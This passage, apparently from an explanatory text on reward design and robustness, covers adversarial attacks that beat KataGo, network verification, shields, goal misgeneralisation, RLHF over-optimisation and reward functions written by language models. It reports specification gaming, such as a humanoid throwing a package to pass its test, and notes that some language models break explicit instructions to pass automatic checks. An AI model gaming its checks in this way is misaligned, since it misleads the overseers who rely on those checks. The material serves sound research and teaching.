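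All three rates apply to a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. The players could look for weaknesses, which made this a harder test than games against ordinary opponents, but they had only four days to do so.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs, called adversaries, that were trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. Each adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It couldn't read the network's parameters, but it could run the network on any position. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

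The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, took one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would treat those stones as dead, but they lowered KataGo's score under Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

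Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human custom. But the researchers had turned off the settings that make it play more like a human, and KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including the ones used to score these games. Its loss was therefore a failure by its own coded rules. Most people would still say it had won, because those rules differ from what people mean by winning.

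The researchers then hard-coded a defence that let KataGo pass only if all its remaining legal moves were inside permanently safe territory. The defended version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it, and it won all 1,000 games against the pass-adversary.

By the 3/n rule, the defended version of KataGo had a chance of losing below about 0.3%, but only against the first adversary. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the defended version, which lost all 1,048 games when it played without search. With a search of 4,096 visits, meaning it examines roughly that many positions before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%.

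The cyclic-adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move that saved the group.

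Both adversaries are poor Go players, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat both adversaries, and the cyclic-adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

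More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave it a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences against new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

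| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | New |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

The defences did work against the attacks used to train them. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries at moderate levels of search. But the later attacks differed in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and KataGo didn't carry over what it had learned from one version to the next. The new attack in the first row instead got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which revived one of the adversary's dead groups.

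Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. One obstacle is that finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. The defended program did become harder to beat. An adversary that wasn't used in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

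These results matter most for systems that face opponents. Usually nobody is trying to make a warehouse robot fail, so ordinary test runs are better evidence of how it will behave, though its surroundings can change after testing.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. The engineer states a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below this limit". A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample.

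Suppose a tiny network sets a robot footballer's running speed, in metres per second, from its distance x to the nearest opponent, in metres. It has two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

speed = h₁ − h₂

The engineer wants to prove that the robot never runs faster than 1.5 metres per second when an opponent is within two metres. A simple verifier first works out the range of each unit. For a distance x between 0 and 2 metres, h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the speed can't exceed 2 metres per second. This bound is too loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur at the same distance.

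The verifier can then split the range at x = 1. Up to 1 metre, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1. Above 1 metre, both units are positive, so the speed is x − (x − 1), which is 1. The two cases cover every distance from 0 to 2 metres, so the property holds. If the engineer had set the limit at 0.9, the verifier could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

Verifiers for larger networks use the same two steps, but with much tighter bounds, and split only where the bounds are too loose. For networks built from units like these, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or show that none exists, for every network. Verifiers therefore work well on some networks and run out of time on others.

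The proof covers only what the network computes. It doesn't show that the distance sensor is accurate, that the motors produce the requested speed or that 1.5 metres per second is safe. Some verifiers can analyse a controller together with a model of what it controls, such as a car that must keep its distance for a set time. These proofs depend on how accurate that model is.

### The size of the proofs in 2025 and 2026

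Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. A tool that two researchers made in two months with the AI coding program Claude Code came second in 2026.

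The networks in the 2026 competition varied widely in size. One widely used set of problems, on aircraft collision avoidance, involves networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, almost as many as OpenAI Five. But the 18 problems for VGG16 concern small changes to particular images, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to the whole picture. A proof that the network gives one photograph the same label after such changes is far more limited than a proof covering 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota.

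How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are hard to verify, so one set of verification problems was limited to transformer image classifiers with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. Rounding complicates this check because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In 2026, a counterexample counted as a definite violation only if running it on the organisers' fixed software produced an exact violation of the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result may still depend on rounding when an output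 is extremely close to the limit.

### Blocking forbidden actions

An engineer who can't prove that a policy avoids an action can sometimes block the action instead. A shield is a separate piece of code that checks each action the policy selects and replaces any that would break a rule. Engineers then only have to verify the shield and its model of the environment, however complicated the policy is.

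A shield often has to act well before the rule is broken. Suppose a robot must not leave the pitch, runs at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so the shield must start braking at least a metre before the line, and earlier on a slippery floor. Waiting until the robot's next step would cross the line is too late. If the shield's calculation is based on better grip than the robot has, the shield can't guarantee that the robot will stay on the pitch.

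KataGo's passing defence works much like a shield, and it shows how blocking one bad action can lead to another. With passing blocked, KataGo could fill in its own safe territory until the opponent was able to capture its stones, so the researchers had to block those moves too. The defence can also force a bad move in a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. Passing may be the right choice there, but the defence doesn't allow it while the points in the seki are still open.

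A shield against fouls would need code that predicts from the robots' positions and speeds whether a tackle will be a foul. If engineers can write that code, the shield can enforce "never foul" more strictly than a penalty in the reward can. But it can't block a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has described, and KataGo's defence did nothing to stop the cyclic attack.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

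A policy can also pass every test during training and then pursue a different goal in a new situation, even if its reward was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Its experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only way to score.

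In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach it reliably, even in levels it had never seen. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward function was not at fault. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would have produced the same rewards in every training level, so the rewards did not favour going for the coin. Moving right was probably easier to learn. A football team that always attacked from left to right in training could have the same problem when the teams changed ends.

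The CoinRun program scored poorly under a correct reward, whereas the boat that circled in a lagoon scored well because its reward was faulty. If the test levels had been like those in training, the 3/n rule wouldn't have caught the CoinRun problem, because every level would have counted as a success.

Even tests with the coin in random places can be misleading, because a program that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline program. The first program may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

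Researchers can also misidentify the goal a program has learned. To test whether the CoinRun program was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The program ran through it and kept going right all 114 times. But its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to being next to the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

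### Preventing the wrong goal

Varying the training levels is the most direct remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coin over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the program learned to find it anywhere. But an engineer must first suspect that the coin's position matters.

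Another remedy is to change which levels the training concentrates on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy trained to nearly maximise its average return can still learn the wrong goal. Under the paper's assumptions, this can't happen if the policy nearly minimises its worst expected regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy). If the coin is rarely away from the right-hand end, a policy that ignores it loses little return on average but has a large regret in the levels where the coin is elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policies that the theorem describes.

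Continuing to train a system after release doesn't remove the problem. A textbook chapter, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, describes a program rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain. While the program was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it kept chopping as fast as it could and cut down the whole forest. Training never stopped, but the trees were gone before later rewards could correct the habit.

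Predicting which goal a program will learn would help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, either one object or two in succession. They then gave each program a choice between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of a program's choices predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the other pairs.

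The programs usually relied more on shape than on colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. In a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, however, a program trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A general rule about shape and colour is therefore a poor guide to what a particular program will do. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts a program's choices from its whole training history. It predicted well in their mazes, but nobody can yet assume that it would work for a robot or a language model.

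### Does a trained policy aim at its reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to say a reinforcement learning system "wants" reward. In the policy gradient, the reward only scales the updates, so the policy doesn't need to represent the reward or try to obtain it.

Turner describes a robot that earns reward when a person presses a button after the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot never pressed the button itself during training, then training has not strengthened computations that lead to pressing it. A capable robot might later work out what the button does and still have no reason to seize it.

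Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it won't necessarily end up producing policies that aim at reward. It selects equally for policies that aim at anything that always comes with reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the maze, a policy that seeks red things will earn just as much reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

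*Reward Function Design* notes that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their own reward system would reinforce taking it. The analogy depends on treating the brain as a reinforcement learning system, so it is weaker evidence about software than the CoinRun experiment.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. Turner later specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that many other algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win.

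CoinRun shows that training on a correct reward doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues that reward. It doesn't rule out that some more capable systems will learn to seek reward for its own sake, which Turner accepts is possible. Turner hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, which may already have learned from text what a reward is.

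## Can people's judgements or a language model replace hand-written rules?

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't score in code. Engineers can train a network to predict people's judgements and use its output as the reward, or describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward code. In both cases, the training algorithm still receives only a number.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

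Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips without writing a reward for them. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly backflip and land upright. Because the researchers judged the clips themselves, the result doesn't show how well outsiders would have done.

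Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts in the simulator, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from a second network, the reward model.
- The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person.
- Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

The reward model gives a number for each step, and the program adds these up over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

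P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 4 about 98%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the gap is 2 and the person picks the first clip. Training then widens the gap slightly, in proportion to 0.12, the probability the model gave the second clip. If the person picks the second clip, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.88, so a surprising answer changes the network more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. For a gap of 2, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.84. It also reduces the adjustment after a surprising answer from 0.88 to about 0.60, which limits the effect of a careless click.

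Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the program. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game *Enduro*, the method did better than training on the real score, because people favoured any progress towards passing another car. In *Q\*bert*, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

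A judge can only compare what the clips show. The usual rewards for these simulated robots penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties because people can't see torque in a video. A person comparing clips of DeepMind's footballing robots might well have preferred the hard kicks that broke the robots' knee gears.

Using short clips also loses part of the appeal of a scoring rule. Someone comparing two-second clips of midfield play has to know which pass is more likely to lead to a win, whereas the author of the eight-line football reward only has to recognise a win.

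### Rules that nobody can read

An engineer can check reward code for a wrong sign, or add up the rewards an agent would get by going around a loop. A reward model is a neural network, so nobody can read it line by line to find out what it leaves out. The engineer can still test whether it ranks two recorded episodes sensibly.

A reward model is also reliable only for behaviour like that in its training clips. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. These captured only part of the real reward, so on the table-tennis game *Pong* the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same rally repeated endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better, so people have to keep comparing clips as the policy changes.

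### The written reward as evidence

A reward function that someone has already written can also serve as a human judgement. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and say the robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They compare this to conversation, where someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

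In one example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise. If it follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If w is a possible true goal and w̃ is the written reward, then

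P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w, w̃))

Here V is how well the behaviour trained on w̃ scores under w in the training environment, and β is how skilled the designer is assumed to be.

Suppose the designer could have written either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and the robot starts with three equally likely goals:

| Possible goal | Value of "prefer dirt" in training | Value of "prefer grass" in training | Chance of writing "prefer dirt" (β = 1) | Probability afterwards |
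|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt is better, lava is harmless | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Dirt is better, lava is terrible | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Grass is better | 8 | 10 | 0.12 | 6% |

From the written reward, the robot can nearly rule out the third goal, but it can't tell which of the first two is right because the training map had no lava. It has to plan without knowing whether lava is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it score each route under every goal it still considered possible and choose the route with the highest worst-case score, which kept it off the lava.

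The same reasoning helps with some proxies that stop matching the goal. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but not afterwards. The written reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have fitted the training map equally well. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. A boat race is similar if points and progress rise together in training, because the designer might have meant to reward either.

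A robot this cautious will avoid anything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would need to ask the designer questions. The calculation also needs a good list of candidate goals. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know which rewards the designer could have chosen from and how each would have made it behave. In the original experiments, which used small grid maps and simple weighted sums, the robot avoided lava reliably when its inputs identified each terrain. It did worse when the written reward used a classifier's labels of dirt, grass or target. The robot looked for possible goals among weighted sums of the raw sensor readings, and such sums can't easily match a reward based on labels.

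### Optimising a learned reward too far

Companies now use reward models mostly to train language models. The language model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. These scores are proxies for the quality of the answer, so Goodhart's law applies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimise such a proxy before its answers get worse.

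Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold score changed.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

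R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. To take round numbers, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 4 it has fallen to 0.8, although the proxy score is still rising.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then only 1 point above it in true quality, on average, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The gold score fell, so the proxies must also have had errors of another kind.

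More comparisons and larger reward models raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance from the original model as one with 1.2 billion. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, only the larger networks learned to block the slip road. Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

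Over-optimisation can still happen without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

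In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Their argument treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about the others. No method can therefore do better, on average, than picking the best of those 2M. The gain is at most

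σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the engineer allows and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since K should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

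They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

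Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Their results are good evidence of how one network falls short of another, but an engineer can't use them to find the peak for real people's preferences.

### How a language model writes a reward

A language model can instead write ordinary reward code, which engineers can read and a simulator can run quickly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern with a program that uses GPT-4:

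1. The engineer supplies a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that list what a reward can measure, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. The program trains a policy on each one that runs.
4. A separate test, called the fitness function, scores each policy on the task.
5. The program writes a summary of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
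6. The language model receives the best candidate with its summary and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka goes round this loop five times and repeats the whole search five times, so one task can take 400 training runs.

One of its rewards was for turning an object in a robot hand. An early version seems to have added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which would have rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows. Other revisions made the reward for the right orientation stricter and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The total became 0.5 times the orientation term plus 0.3 times the closeness term, minus 0.2 times the spin penalty.

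Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. It matched or beat the rewards written by the tasks' own designers on 24 of them, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured the designers. But Eureka could pick the best of hundreds of candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison, and few engineers would try 400 versions by hand.

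### Better searches in 2026

Eureka builds each new round on the best candidate reward function so far and can get stuck. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree and searches it somewhat as AlphaZero searches moves, dividing its effort between rewards that have scored well and ones it has seldom tried. The language model can change a term, adjust the weights, combine parts of several good rewards, review the edits that led to a candidate, or write something deliberately different.

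They tested it on 17 tasks. On the seven from a simulator called Isaac Gym, each system could try 80 rewards. The table gives the average score, where 0 matches training on the fitness function alone and 1 matches training on the human reward. Revolve, another system, evolves a population of reward functions.

| System | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Revolve | 0.67 | 2.03 |
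| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 |

With the weaker language model, only RF-Agent beat the human rewards on average. But one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, strongly affects these averages. The human reward did only slightly better there than the fitness function alone, so any real success gives a very high normalised score. RF-Agent with GPT-4o scored about 10.7 on it. Without that task, its average falls to about 1.34 and Eureka's to about 1.19, so both still beat the human rewards, but by much less.

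In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka and RF-Agent on the same 17 tasks with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their own system, also called MLREF, stores named reward terms so that a term that worked can't be lost in a bad revision. It averaged 3.29 on the Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka, but about nine-tenths of its lead over RF-Agent came from the cabinet task. On ten tasks with two robot hands, the average success rates were 71% for MLREF, 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, and MLREF was best on only two of the ten. It seems safe to conclude that these systems can match or beat expert rewards on many simulated tasks, but their ranking is much less certain.

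### When the package arrives by air

All these searches used a fitness function that came with the benchmark. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can pass such a test while ignoring the instructions. A simulated humanoid was told to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target.

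The RDA system uses GPT-5, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), to split the instruction into steps, write candidate rewards and assess videos of the trained policies. GPT-5 scores each step from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the candidate with the best average score and uses the explanations to revise the steps and the reward code.

In one round, the robot leaned its torso on the package instead of using both hands. The model scored the hand-contact step 0.5 and traced the problem to the reward for forward movement, which outweighed the reward for contact. It then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact that is high only if both hands are touching it, so pushing the package with either hand off earned no reward.

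Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four longer humanoid tasks. "Alignment" is how well videos of the policy matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
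| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task, RDA's policy reached full success early, when its alignment was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the alignment to 0.68, so an engineer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped too soon.

### Instructions about order

Some instructions require memory, such as the one telling the robot to turn the same way twice. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write two rewards for each task. One scores the choice of the next subtask, and its code can take the previous subtask into account. The other scores how the robot carries out the current subtask. They compared this with a single "flat" reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

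In a rescue game, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In a household simulator, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In a cooking game, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the instructions as well as possible, according to hand-written scoring code:

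| Reward | Rescue | Household | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing task reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a flat reward from GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| With two levels of reward from GPT-4o | 69% | 62.5% | 93% |

In the first two tasks, a flat reward can't express the required order, and GPT-4o's code often referred to the previous delivery through variables that didn't exist. In the cooking game, a flat reward could express the order, but only one candidate did so correctly. Chopping an onion is much easier to recognise from a subtask named "chop onion" than from coordinates.

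The researchers also asked 30 people to rate videos from the rescue and cooking games from 1 to 5. The two-level policies averaged 4.47 for following the chopping order, while the flat ones averaged 1.70. The ratings were similar for avoiding danger while carrying supplies, a behaviour that a flat reward can express.

### Who decides whether the behaviour is right?

These systems all need a way to tell whether a policy has done what the engineer wanted. Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF use a coded test. Eureka assumes that the designer can already query a true reward, and searches for another reward that is easier to learn from. The language model therefore writes the reward that guides learning, while the coded test still defines the goal. For football, the model might write something like OpenAI Five's 21 reward terms, given a test that counts wins. If that test ignores injuries, the search won't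 favour rewards that prevent them.

Qian and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the code, but the task itself still has to be in code already. Their method starts with existing rewards for the task and its subtasks, and discards candidates whose policies score too low on these. Nobody checks whether the policies follow the written instructions about order and manner until someone watches the result.

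A coded test takes few resources to run, is repeatable and can be inspected. It works well when success is easy to define, and is least suitable when it matters how the goal is achieved. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models to write driving rewards and suggests the task success rate as the fitness function. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a car that crashes and one that waits too long could get the same score. The system also lets a person add measurements that the reward can use.

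A vision-language model can judge manner from a written instruction, and it caught the leaning robot. In a test on two tasks, adding its analysis of the videos raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. But like a reward model, the judge is a network that nobody can read. Lee and colleagues also measured alignment with a model, GPT-4.1, so mistakes it shares with GPT-5 could make the results look better than they are. They acknowledge that vision-language models still miss fine visual detail. Over-optimisation is probably a smaller danger than with a reward model, because the judge chooses among at most 40 reward functions per search and doesn't score every training step. A larger search would be more likely to select a reward function that the judge wrongly rates highly.

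People are still the most direct judges of what they want, and they don't have to judge often. One Eureka search produces 80 policies, so a person who spent a minute on each would need 80 minutes, much less than the computing time for 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues showed that people's written comments could guide the revisions in place of a numerical score. A person may also notice a fault that nobody thought to mention in the instruction, such as a robot that pushes the package correctly but knocks over a chair. But a minute of video will seldom show a rare failure and can't show the stress on a knee gear, so the engineer still needs measurements and many test runs.

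## Do systems that take plain-language instructions remove the problem?

Language models remove much of the work of turning goals into code, since people can now state many goals in a sentence and get roughly what they expect. But engineers still use coded rules to train these models to follow instructions, and some models break explicit instructions to pass an automatic check.

### Ten tasks for a humanoid robot

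An untrained football policy can't interpret the words "win the match", but a language model has already learned what people usually take for granted when they say them. If a coach asks one for a plan to win on Saturday, it will normally suggest tactics and rest rather than attacking the opposing goalkeeper, even though the coach ruled nothing out.

The same is now partly true of physical tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models controlled it by writing and running code. Each of the ten tasks has a simple goal and a separate test of success, for example:

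| Goal | Test of success |
|---|---|
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | The last key presses match the melody |
| Put all the laundry from a chair into the washing machine | Every piece is in the drum |
| Pour the kettle's water through a coffee dripper | At least 150 ml goes through and at most 5% spills |
| Water every potted plant | Each pot gets at least 60 ml and at most 20% spills |

Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack, and no model got all the laundry into the machine. These failures seem to come from clumsiness rather than misunderstanding, since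 "put the dish in the rack" is hard to misread.

DeepMind's footballing robots needed a weighted list of rewards and about two billion steps of training, whereas Artificial Analysis wrote no reward function to teach its robot to water plants. However, a language model often relies on a movement controller trained by someone else. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Engineers commonly train such controllers with rewards for speed, balance and smooth movement, so the controller still depends on coded rules, even though the person giving the instruction doesn't write them.

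Artificial Analysis also had to write a coded test of success for every task, and the tests contain numbers that the goals do not. A robot that gave each plant 55 ml of water would fail, though the plants' owner might be happy with the result. A robot that watered every pot and then dropped the kettle would pass the test as listed. A flaw in these tests would only make the measurement of a model's ability inaccurate, but if someone trained a model on the same scores, the flaw would affect what the model learned.

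### How a model learns to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This gives it knowledge but doesn't train it to follow instructions. After "Write a report on the match", a model with only this training could continue with "and hand it in by Friday", because the phrase might come from a teacher's list of homework.

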